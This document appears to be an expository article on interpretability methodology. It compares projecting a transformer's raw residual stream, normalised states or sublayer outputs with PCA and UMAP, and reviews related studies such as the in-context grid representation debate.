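# Which internal signal to project from a transformer: the residual stream, normalised states or sublayer outputs

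## The signals inside a transformer block and what a projection keeps of them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4096 coordinates and passes through a stack of 32 blocks, each of which changes it. The model then uses the final vector at the last position to predict the next token. To study how a model organises what it processes, researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) or Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) to project these vectors down to two or three dimensions, which they can plot.

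*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces the practice of projecting a network's internal states back to 1991, when Elman applied PCA to those of a small recurrent network and followed their path as it processed a sentence word by word. A transformer gives the analyst more to choose from, because each block produces several different vectors per token. These all have the same number of coordinates, so PCA can be applied to any of them, but the resulting plots can look quite different. A reader who does not know which vector was projected can easily misread the plot.

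### One token through a block

A transformer block contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. The residual stream is the vector kept for each token position, to which every sublayer adds its output. Researchers say that a sublayer "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it, terms that go back to Elhage and colleagues (2021).

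Most large models use pre-norm blocks, which rescale the input of each sublayer and leave the stream itself alone. The original transformer of 2017 rescaled the stream after each addition instead, but pre-norm has largely replaced that design in large models, as Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) note in *KiteNorm*. (Some models build their blocks in other ways again, and a later section takes them up.)

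Take one token as it enters block $\ell$, and write $h^{\ell-1}$ for its raw state, meaning the residual stream before any normalisation. The equations below follow Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, with a separate symbol for the sum halfway through the block, as in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues' *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024):

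$$
\begin{aligned}
f^{\ell} &= \mathrm{N}_1(h^{\ell-1}) &&\text{normalised state for attention}\\
a^{\ell} &= \mathrm{Attn}(f^{\ell}) &&\text{attention output}\\
\tilde h^{\ell} &= h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} &&\text{raw state after attention}\\
g^{\ell} &= \mathrm{N}_2(\tilde h^{\ell}) &&\text{normalised state for the MLP}\\
m^{\ell} &= \mathrm{MLP}(g^{\ell}) &&\text{MLP output}\\
h^{\ell} &= \tilde h^{\ell} + m^{\ell} &&\text{raw state after the MLP}
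\end{aligned}
$$

The first normalisation $\mathrm{N}_1$ makes a rescaled copy of the raw state. Attention reads this copy and those at earlier positions (which the second line omits to save space), and outputs $a^{\ell}$, the sum of the outputs of its parallel heads. The model adds $a^{\ell}$ to the raw state, normalises a copy of the result, passes that copy through the MLP, and adds the MLP's output too. The normalised copies $f^{\ell}$ and $g^{\ell}$ are never added to the stream.

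Stacking the blocks and unrolling the sums gives

$$
h^{\ell} = h^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{k} + m^{k}\right),
$$

where $h^0$ is the vector the token starts with. The raw state at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far. The change across one whole block, $u^{\ell} = a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$, is the block's update. After the last block the model normalises once more and multiplies by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary.

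In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded six vectors per block, one for each line of the equations.

| Capture point | Vector | What it is | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $f^{\ell}$ | normalised state before attention | read by attention |
| 2 | $a^{\ell}$ | attention output | written to the stream |
| 3 | $\tilde h^{\ell}$ | raw state after attention | running total |
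| 4 | $g^{\ell}$ | normalised state before the MLP | read by the MLP |
| 5 | $m^{\ell}$ | MLP output | written to the stream |
| 6 | $h^{\ell}$ | raw state after the MLP | running total |

The 32 blocks of LLaMa-7B therefore give 192 vectors per token, or about 25 million across the 64 passages of 2048 tokens.

Ning and colleagues call points 3 and 6 "post-add" and all the others "pre-add". "Pre-add" therefore includes both the inputs and the outputs of a sublayer, although only the outputs are added to the residual stream. When they compare attention with MLPs, the "pre-add" vectors they plot are the sublayer outputs, points 2 and 5.

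Where in a block the residual stream is read can also matter. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) ran PCA at several positions along the stream, and the state just after the attention sublayer of layer 11 best separated the two classes under study, judging by eye. An analyst who saved only the state at the end of each block, as many do, could not have made that plot.

### What normalisation does to a vector

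Two versions of the operation $\mathrm{N}$ are in common use. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$
\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta,
\qquad
\mu = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i,\quad
\sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i-\mu)^2}.
$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The model learns the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ in training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little of the useful work, and proposed RMSNorm, which drops it:

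$$
\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},
\qquad
\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2}.
$$

Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm; the Llama models use RMSNorm.

Since $\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of $x$, RMSNorm rescales every vector to length $\sqrt d$ before applying the gain. LayerNorm first removes the component of $x$ along $\mathbf{1}$, then rescales in the same way. In most models that component is small. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that in six of them the raw states were, on average, at close to 90 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$. In GPT-2 XL, the average angle was about 101 degrees.

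The gain is applied last and turns the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. For example, dividing a raw state of $(3, 4)$ by its root mean square, about 3.54, gives $(0.85, 1.13)$. A gain of $(2, 0.5)$ then makes the normalised state $(1.70, 0.57)$, which changes the vector's angle from the first axis from 53 to 18 degrees. A raw state of $(30, 40)$ would give the same result.

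Normalisation removes the raw state's length and changes its direction, and both matter for a plot. Dividing a raw state by its own length, which gives a unit-length state, removes the length but keeps the direction. Gupta and colleagues measured the average angle between the raw state and the normalised state that attention receives, and found 11 degrees in Pythia-6.9B, 49 in GPT-Neo 1.3B and about 20 in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which cannot change the direction without a gain, so the gain must account for all of its 20 degrees.

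The paper's measurements of length support this. In GPT-2 XL the raw states had an average norm of 237, with a standard deviation of 37 and a maximum of 7186. After the first normalisation the average was 21.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a maximum of 37. The learned gain and bias nearly halve the length from $\sqrt d$, which is 40 for GPT-2 XL, although the paper describes their effect on length as marginal. In GPT-Neo 1.3B they reduce it from about 45 to 6.7.

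Normalisation matters for a projection, even though interpretability papers routinely leave it out of their equations. Barez and colleagues omit it for the standard reason that, for a fixed input, LayerNorm is close to a linear map plus a constant, and one can fold most of it into the weights of the next layer, leaving a single scaling number. That is a good reason when the aim is to break down one prediction into contributions, but a projection puts thousands of tokens into one picture, and the scaling number differs from token to token.

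*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains structural probes, which are linear maps fitted so that distances between projected words match distances in the sentence's syntax tree. Such a probe works on differences between word vectors, so the bias $\beta$ cancels. It can learn to compensate for the mean subtraction and the gain, because both are fixed linear maps, but not for the division by $\sigma$. On GPT-2, the probes recovered at best 77.6 percent of the tree's edges from raw states and 77.4 percent from normalised ones, with a noticeable gap only at the deepest points.

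Applying the normalisation gain can change the result of PCA. Training a probe on a target can adjust its weights to compensate for the scale of each coordinate, but PCA uses the coordinates at the scale they come in. If the gain multiplies a coordinate by 3, it multiplies the variance of that coordinate by 9, and the principal components change accordingly.

### PCA, with and without centring

PCA looks for the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Given vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, form the covariance matrix

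$$
C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\top}.
$$

The variance of the data along a unit vector $w$ is $w^{\top}Cw$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix. The first principal component, PC1, is the $w$ that maximises this variance. Each later component maximises it among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of $C$, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Many textbooks divide by $n-1$ when computing $C$, which leaves these directions unchanged. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows each vector's coordinates along the first two components and discards the rest.

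Variance is computed from squared distances, so a vector ten times as far from the mean as its neighbours counts a hundred times as much, and a few very long vectors can determine the direction of PC1. A direction's variance also does not necessarily reflect its importance, since a direction may matter a great deal to the model's computation and still rank fortieth by variance.

The definition subtracts the mean first. Some analysts skip that step, and then the matrix they decompose is

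$$
M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^{\top} = C + \bar x\,\bar x^{\top}.
$$

The extra term makes uncentred PCA favour directions close to the mean vector. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper on trading signals, makes the same distinction. It describes uncentred PCA as detecting "signal energy relative to the origin" and centred PCA as detecting dispersion around the mean. Suppose the data have mean $(10, 0)$, variance 1 along the first axis and variance 4 along the second. Centred PCA gives the second axis as PC1 because its variance is larger. Uncentred PCA gives the first, because the mean square is $100 + 1 = 101$ along that axis and $4$ along the second.

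The first uncentred direction is the mean direction only in restricted circumstances, as Kim and You (2023) find in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*. A folk theorem holds that the two are always the same, so that one can discard the first direction and carry on with the second. According to *Large Signal Libraries*, they coincide exactly when the data have no covariance between the mean direction and the directions orthogonal to it, and the mean direction carries more energy than any of those. Otherwise the first direction is a blend of mean and spread. It still tends towards the mean, as *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows with bounds on the eigenvalues.

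Ning and colleagues run PCA without centring for their plots, to keep the origin in place. This is defensible because the origin in a residual stream means "nothing added", and an uncentred plot shows how far each vector lies from it in the plotted directions. However, one of the two axes may mostly capture something all the vectors share, so one cannot assume without checking that "PC1" in such a figure is the direction of largest variance.

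### UMAP and the choice of distance

Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced UMAP in *UMAP* (2018). It is a nonlinear method that aims to keep neighbours together. It links each vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, with stronger links for closer neighbours and $k$ chosen by the analyst. It then looks for a layout in two or three dimensions whose neighbourhood graph matches the original as closely as possible. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains that a small $k$ favours fine local detail and a larger one favours the broad arrangement.

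The axes of a UMAP plot have no meaning, and UMAP does not reliably preserve shapes. Ning and colleagues therefore go back to PCA to study the curve that token positions trace through the space.

"Nearest" depends on a distance, and here the length of vectors comes in again. Euclidean distance satisfies

$$
\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\cos\theta,
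$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Cosine distance is $1-\cos\theta$. Multiply $x$ by ten and the first quantity changes while the second stays put. Consider the vectors $(1,0)$, $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$. By Euclidean distance the first lies 9 away from the second and only 1.4 from the third, so its nearest neighbour is the vector at right angles to it. By cosine distance the first and second coincide.

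Ning and colleagues use cosine distance for their UMAP plots because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. If that is right, a vector's length matters little. Cosine distance also keeps vectors of extreme length from distorting the neighbourhoods. But it gives a very short vector the same weight as a very long one, even if the short one has almost no effect on the residual stream.

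Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours identically when all vectors have the same length, because the formula above then reduces to a constant times $1-\cos\theta$. Euclidean distance on unit-length states therefore gives the same neighbours as cosine distance on raw states. Normalised states from a single depth come close to having equal lengths, given how little their lengths varied in GPT-2 XL. With raw states, the two distances can give different neighbours, so the analyst has to choose between them.

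### Why a total can hide a small addition

Suppose a sublayer does something interesting, and the analyst plots the raw state after it. Will the interesting thing show? Let $h$ be the raw state before the addition and $u$ the vector added, each varying from token to token, with means $\bar h$ and $\bar u$. By definition

$$
\mathrm{Cov}(h+u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big((h-\bar h)+(u-\bar u)\big)\big((h-\bar h)+(u-\bar u)\big)^{\top}\right],
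$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$
\mathrm{Cov}(h+u) = \mathrm{Cov}(h) + \mathrm{Cov}(u) + \mathrm{Cov}(h,u) + \mathrm{Cov}(u,h).
$$

The last two, the cross terms, measure how much $h$ and $u$ vary together. PCA of the total uses only the sum of all four terms.

Suppose that along some direction $h$ has a standard deviation of 10 and $u$ has a standard deviation of 1, so their variances are 100 and 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the total variance is 101, and the sublayer accounts for about one percent of it. If they are correlated, the cross terms can add or subtract up to 20, so the total can be anywhere from 81 to 121. A small addition can therefore affect the plot more through its correlation with $h$ than through its own variance, and the plot does not separate these two effects.

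A worse case arises when $u$ varies in a direction where $h$ barely does. Suppose $h$ has variances of 100 and 25 along two directions and almost none along a third, and $u$ varies only along the third, with variance 1. PCA on the total ranks the sublayer's entire contribution third, so a two-dimensional plot omits it. PCA on $u$ alone would make that third direction PC1.

One has to measure how large the cross terms are in trained models. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) writes out the same sum for a single coordinate, then drops the covariance, assuming that a sublayer's output correlates only weakly with its input. This simplification is common in theoretical work, but it may not hold in a trained network. The size of $h$ also matters. Pre-norm fixes the scale of each sublayer's input but not the scale of the stream, which can grow with depth, as *Fill the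 GAP* (2026) points out. Where the stream grows faster than the sublayer outputs added to it, later sublayers become harder to see in the total.

### Three positions

One can defend any of the three signals. The raw state is the running total, and everything later sublayers can use at that position has to pass through it. The argument for the normalised state is that sublayers in a pre-norm block receive only this rescaled copy, so a picture of what the model works with should show it. The sublayer output is the only one of the three that shows what a particular sublayer contributed.

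Another argument for projecting sublayer outputs concerns information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the state and the updates from individual components as separate places to observe a model. It ranks the updates above the state because they add up to the state, but cannot be recovered from the state alone. This holds for the full set of updates together with the starting vector. Plots usually show a single sublayer output, and the total cannot be worked out from that.

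Much of the disagreement depends on facts about trained models. The raw state's norm grows with depth, and it is unclear whether a plot should show this growth or remove it. A few tokens carry massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, and it is not obvious which of the three signals still gives a useful plot when they are present. If attention and MLP outputs occupy different regions of the space, a plot of the residual stream, which adds them together, mixes two populations that an analyst might want to keep apart. All three positions also assume a pre-norm block, which some models do not have.

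## The case for projecting the raw residual stream

The case for projecting the raw state rests on the design of the pre-norm transformer. Everything the later layers compute depends on the raw states at the current depth. Those states have the same coordinates at every depth, and each is an exact sum of what earlier sublayers added. An analyst who finds a direction in a plot can also edit the state along it at the same place in the network. Each of these claims is true in some form, but often a weaker form than plotting requires.

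### What the raw states determine

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, state the completeness claim precisely and call it the residual Markov property. For a prompt of $t$ tokens, the probabilities of the next token depend only on

$$
\{h^{\ell}_1, h^{\ell}_2, \dots, h^{\ell}_t\},
$$

the raw states of all $t$ positions at any one depth $\ell$. How the network arrived at those states makes no difference. The proof is short. In the next block, attention works from normalised copies of these states and uses fixed weights. The MLP then does the same at each position. The states at depth $\ell$ therefore fix those at $\ell+1$, which fix those at $\ell+2$, and so on up to the output. As a check, the team copied raw states between runs on different tasks, at every layer of six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They found no difference between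 the patched and original output distributions.

The normalised states at one depth do not fully determine what the model does next, because they leave out the length of the raw states. For example, the raw states $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ share one normalised state, so if everything else is equal, attention adds the same vector to both, say $(1,0)$. The sums are $(4,4)$ and $(31,40)$. The addition turns the short vector by about 8 degrees and the long one by about 1, so the next sublayer receives different inputs. A single sublayer output does not fully determine what the model does next either.

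Completeness holds only for the states at all positions together, whereas many plots show only the last token. The last token's state at layer 10 does not determine the output, because attention in later layers also reads the other positions. Completeness also covers only the next token. When the model generates the token after that, attention at every layer reads the earlier positions again, including their states at depths below $\ell$.

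*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts lead to different hidden states. GPT-2 meets those conditions, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). In principle the hidden states therefore identify the prompt, although computing the prompt from them is hard. This helps a two-dimensional plot very little, because the theorem guarantees only that the states of two prompts differ somewhere, and the difference may be tiny.

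### One coordinate system at every depth

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. What a sublayer writes into some of the stream's dimensions stays there until another sublayer cancels it, so a much later sublayer can read it. The whole stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour only if the weights of all layers are rotated with it, so the layers share one coordinate system. *Talking Heads* documents such channels in two language models, where later layers read features from small subspaces that earlier layers wrote to.

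An analyst can draw a token's path through the layers only because the layers share coordinates. If each layer had its own axes, a line from layer 5 to layer 6 would mean nothing.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured how much continuity there is. For each of the 4096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, they correlated its value at one sublayer with its value at the next, across 1000 passages of text. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They describe this continuity as unexpected, but the residual connection alone would produce a good deal of it. If a coordinate has standard deviation $s_h$ and a sublayer adds something uncorrelated with standard deviation $s_u$, the correlation between before and after is

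$$
r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s_u^2/s_h^2}}.
$$

When $s_u$ is three quarters of $s_h$, this gives 0.8, and when $s_u$ is a tenth of $s_h$, it gives 0.995. A network that added large, unrelated vectors at every step would still look continuous from one step to the next.

A direction may also change meaning from layer to layer, even though the layers share coordinates. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons clear out old content, which would free those dimensions for something else. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a linear map carries one layer's states almost perfectly onto the next layer's. That is not enough to justify a path plot on fixed axes, because a linear map can rotate and stretch the states and the plot does not correct for either.

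### Sums, edits and Hewitt's objection

PCA fits the additive structure well because projection is itself linear. Let the columns of $W$ be the two plotted directions and $\bar x$ the mean that PCA subtracted. Then

$$
W^{\top}(h + u - \bar x) = W^{\top}(h - \bar x) + W^{\top}u.
$$

If one uses a linear projection to plot a token's residual stream before and after a sublayer, the arrow between the two points is the projection of that sublayer's output. UMAP plots and plots of normalised states do not have this property. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the stream's additive structure critical because it lets one treat features in the stream as linear combinations of what earlier components added.

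Computer scientist John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects to drawing much more from it than that. Suppose one adds a vector $v$ to the state at layer $q$. One might hope that the state at a later layer $\ell$ shifts by $v$, or at least by some simple function of $v$. But the sublayers in between now receive different inputs, so their outputs change as well. In the notation used here,

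$$
h'^{\,\ell} = h^{\ell} + v + \sum_{k=q+1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta a^{k} + \Delta m^{k}\right),
$$

where $\Delta a^k$ and $\Delta m^k$ are the changes in the later attention and MLP outputs. Normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear, and attention also brings in other positions, so nothing in the architecture makes the last term small or simple. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense. Its current state is a sum over all layers in which the latest has weight one and the others have weight zero.

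Hewitt denies that an MLP's output is a linear combination of the columns of its last weight matrix, because the formula in the note normalises after that matrix. This part of the objection does not apply to pre-norm blocks, which normalise before the MLP. The main objection does not depend on this detail, and it seems right. The sum accounts exactly for a completed run, but it does not show how moving an earlier point in a plot would affect the later ones. Hewitt accepts that additive edits often work, perhaps because residual connections make suitable functions easy to learn, and asks only that researchers justify such methods by their results.

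### Belief states in small transformers

One of the most striking shapes in raw states comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from sources whose workings they knew completely. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. An ideal observer who sees only the letters would hold a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after each letter $x$ by

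$$
\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.
$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of three probabilities, and entry $(i, j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from hidden state $i$ to $j$. The three probabilities sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. The researchers ran it on all possible inputs, took the raw states at every position after the last layer, and fitted a linear map from states to correct beliefs. The mapped states reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on a fifth of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs before fitting, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not forced the data into the expected shape.

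A single layer was enough for Mess3, but not for another source, Random-Random-XOR. That source has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. No single layer represented their geometry well, and the regression recovered it only from the concatenated raw states of all layers. This is expected given the limits on completeness, because the last layer only has to determine the next-token prediction. Distinctions that matter for later tokens can remain in lower layers, where later positions can still read them.

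The experiment by Shai and colleagues shows that raw states can contain a rich geometry in linear form, but it gives no reason to prefer them to normalised states. The final normalised states did slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.0003 against 0.0004 for the raw ones. The experiment also used regression towards a known answer, which can find a pattern even if it accounts for very little of the variance. PCA has no such target, so an analyst who did not already know what to look for might not have found the geometry.

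### Paths through depth

Fernando and Guitchounts applied PCA to the raw residual stream. They took the last token of each of 1000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded its state before each attention and MLP sublayer, which gave 64 points per passage. They then pooled the states from all passages and depths, subtracted one overall mean and plotted the first two components. The passages followed a similar curved path, with larger steps in the last third of the network. They define velocity as the length of the difference between consecutive states, which is the norm of the sublayer output. It was larger for MLPs than for attention.

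Pooling the layers and subtracting one mean from all of them leaves the differences between layers in the data, so the two axes may mostly describe depth rather than the text. Later layers also influence the axes more because their vectors are longer, a problem that a later section examines.

The same study tested whether one can edit the state from the plot. It laid a grid over the plane of the first two components and, for each grid point $z$, replaced the raw state entering a chosen layer with

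$$
x = Vz + \bar x,
$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two components. The prompt was a line of film dialogue, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." This is a drastic edit. It does not just move the state within the plane but also overwrites the other 4094 dimensions with their average values, and with them most of what the state held about the prompt. Adding $V(z'-z)$ to the existing state would have moved it from $z$ to $z'$ and left the rest alone. Fernando and Guitchounts concede that their version may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes.

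The results also differ between the two versions of the paper. In the full paper, states moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned towards the normal path, while those moved at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far away. The later conference version reports that states moved back towards the originals at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers. Only layer 7 recovers in both versions, which is weak evidence that the network generally corrects itself.

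### Models that repeat a block

The assumption that states share coordinates is easiest to defend in recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block many times before they output a token. Every pass uses the same weights, so a direction has the same role on the fifth pass as on the fiftieth. We can't assume this for a transformer with 32 different blocks.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to the states of all tokens in a sequence, over all passes, and plotted individual tokens along the first six components. Many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others orbited, such as "3" in a school maths problem, and the token "wrong" in an unsafe question drifted steadily in one direction. The drift might let the model count its passes, though this is a guess from the shape of the path. The patterns recurred when the model started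 from different random states.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with three separate loops, at layer 4, layers 5–6 and layer 7. They fitted a new PCA for each sequence, on its states from all depths and passes together. The plots show tight arcs inside each loop and long jumps between loops. To confirm this without relying on the plots, they divided the length of each jump by the average step length within the preceding loop, and the ratio was far above one. The model also injects random noise when it applies a looped block, which may account for part of the jump. In later checkpoints, the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 50 to 60 degrees, so the steps were further from orthogonal than the paper's phrase "increasingly orthogonal" suggests.

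An orbit in a plot can mislead, because a path that returns to its starting point in two dimensions may not have returned in the others. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) guards against this by testing for a return in the full state and using PCA only to draw the path. It also fits a separate PCA with its own scale to each example, so readers cannot compare the size or orientation of the loops between panels.

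### A grid in the residual stream

The sharpest dispute about a plot of raw states concerns an experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*). They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and took a long random walk between neighbouring words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words from the walk, but not the grid itself. At each point in the walk, they took the raw states after layer 26 for the latest 50 tokens, averaged them for each word, and ran PCA on the 16 averages. With enough context, the first two components showed the grid.

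They interpreted this as the model reorganising its representations to solve the task. Two findings supported this interpretation. First, the geometry formed shortly before the model's accuracy rose. Second, when they edited the last token's state so that its first two components matched those of a different word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word in 57 percent of cases, against 17 percent without the edit. The figure rose to 68 percent when they matched three components. They called the causal link strong but incomplete.

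*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. An induction circuit repeats earlier word pairs using two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the next position, and induction heads use this to find what followed the current word last time. In a random walk, any word that followed the current one before is a valid neighbour, so the model can succeed without a map of the grid.

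The picture could then be a side effect. If previous-token heads mix each word with the one before it, averaging over many occurrences mixes each word with all its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors $e_i$ and a single step,

$$
\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j,
$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of word $i$'s neighbours. PCA of the random vectors showed no structure, while PCA of the mixed ones showed the grid. The reason is that adding the neighbours' average nearly doubles any pattern that changes slowly across the grid and nearly cancels any that flips from one word to the next. Once PCA has subtracted the mean, the slowest patterns left run from left to right and from top to bottom, and these become the two axes of the plot.

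Switching off attention heads in the real model suggested the same thing. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy fell from about 90 percent to about 40 percent, but the grid remained in the plot. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, accuracy fell to about 30 percent and the grid broke up. Removing random heads left accuracy at about 85 percent. Arditi acknowledges that the account still has gaps. Real heads transform what they copy, and the grid appears only late in the text even though previous-token heads work from the start.

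Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replied with a different ablation, deleting the plotted subspace instead of the heads. Removing three dimensions found by PCA cut accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Without the top 32 previous-token heads accuracy was 28 percent, and removing the subspace as well took it to 20, close to the 18.8 percent expected from chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help. (The reply misreports one of Arditi's results, however: removing induction heads did not destroy the geometry.)

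These results conflict less than they appear to. The three deleted dimensions contain information about which word is present and which came before it, which an induction circuit needs. Deleting them would therefore hurt performance even if no part of the model used the words' grid arrangement. The edits by Park and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way, because moving a state to another word's place in the plot also makes it resemble that word. So the model uses the subspace, but nobody has shown that it uses the grid arrangement within it.

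Later tests of whether models can use the arrangement for anything else have mostly been negative. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b. The models continued a walk well when it was in their own partly written answer, but poorly when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although the geometry was about equally good in both cases. They also did badly at learning a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" from examples, though several did much better once the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The paper concludes that the representations are largely inert.

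For the grid, the evidence currently favours the by-product account, but that account may not hold for other tasks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models infer a concept from context and found a subspace in the middle and late layers that, according to their causal tests, is central to the predictions. The shape of a plot cannot show whether a structure is a by-product, because the same shape can appear when the model succeeds and when it fails.

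### What two dimensions leave out

The raw residual stream is a complete state, but projecting it onto the two directions of largest variance may leave out the structure that matters for behaviour.

Park and colleagues repeated their experiment with the days of the week, arranged in a ring in a scrambled order. After layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the usual order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. Someone who saw only the standard plot of the first two components would have concluded that the model had ignored the new order. In Llama-3.2-1B, a ring of unrelated words likewise appeared in the second and third components.

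Readers of a raw-state plot therefore need to know how much of the variance the two axes capture and what the next few components look like. It also helps to know whether the captured variance comes mostly from a few tokens with massive activations or from content inherited from earlier layers. A pattern's absence from the plot is weak evidence that the raw state lacks it.

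## The case for projecting normalised states

The sublayers of a pre-norm block read only normalised copies of the state, so the distance between two raw states can include differences that have no effect on the next sublayer. The raw states $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ from the earlier example are 45 apart, yet attention receives the same vector from both. Normalised states are therefore the right vectors to compare when looking for tokens that give a sublayer similar inputs.

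This argument is sound, but it does not settle what to plot, because researchers use the word "normalising" for three different operations.

### Three operations with one name

An analyst can divide a raw state by its length, apply the model's normalisation without the learned gain, or apply the full operation with the gain. The last two depend on whether the model uses RMSNorm or LayerNorm.

| Operation | Formula | Where the results lie |
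|---|---|---|
| Division by length | $x/\lVert x\rVert$ | sphere of radius 1 |
| RMSNorm without gain | $\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$ | sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ |
| LayerNorm without gain | $\sqrt d\,(x-\mu\mathbf 1)/\lVert x-\mu\mathbf 1\rVert$ | the part of that sphere at right angles to $\mathbf 1$ |
| RMSNorm with gain | $\gamma\odot\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$ | ellipsoid centred on the origin |
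| LayerNorm with gain and bias | $\gamma\odot\sqrt d\,(x-\mu\mathbf 1)/\lVert x-\mu\mathbf 1\rVert+\beta$ | flat slice of an ellipsoid, centred on $\beta$ |

RMSNorm without gain divides a state by its length and multiplies the result by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the state's dimension, so PCA plots of RMSNorm outputs and unit-length states differ only in scale. LayerNorm also removes the component along $\mathbf 1$, the vector of ones, which places its outputs on the hyperplane orthogonal to $\mathbf 1$, as Brody, Alon and Yahav showed in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023).

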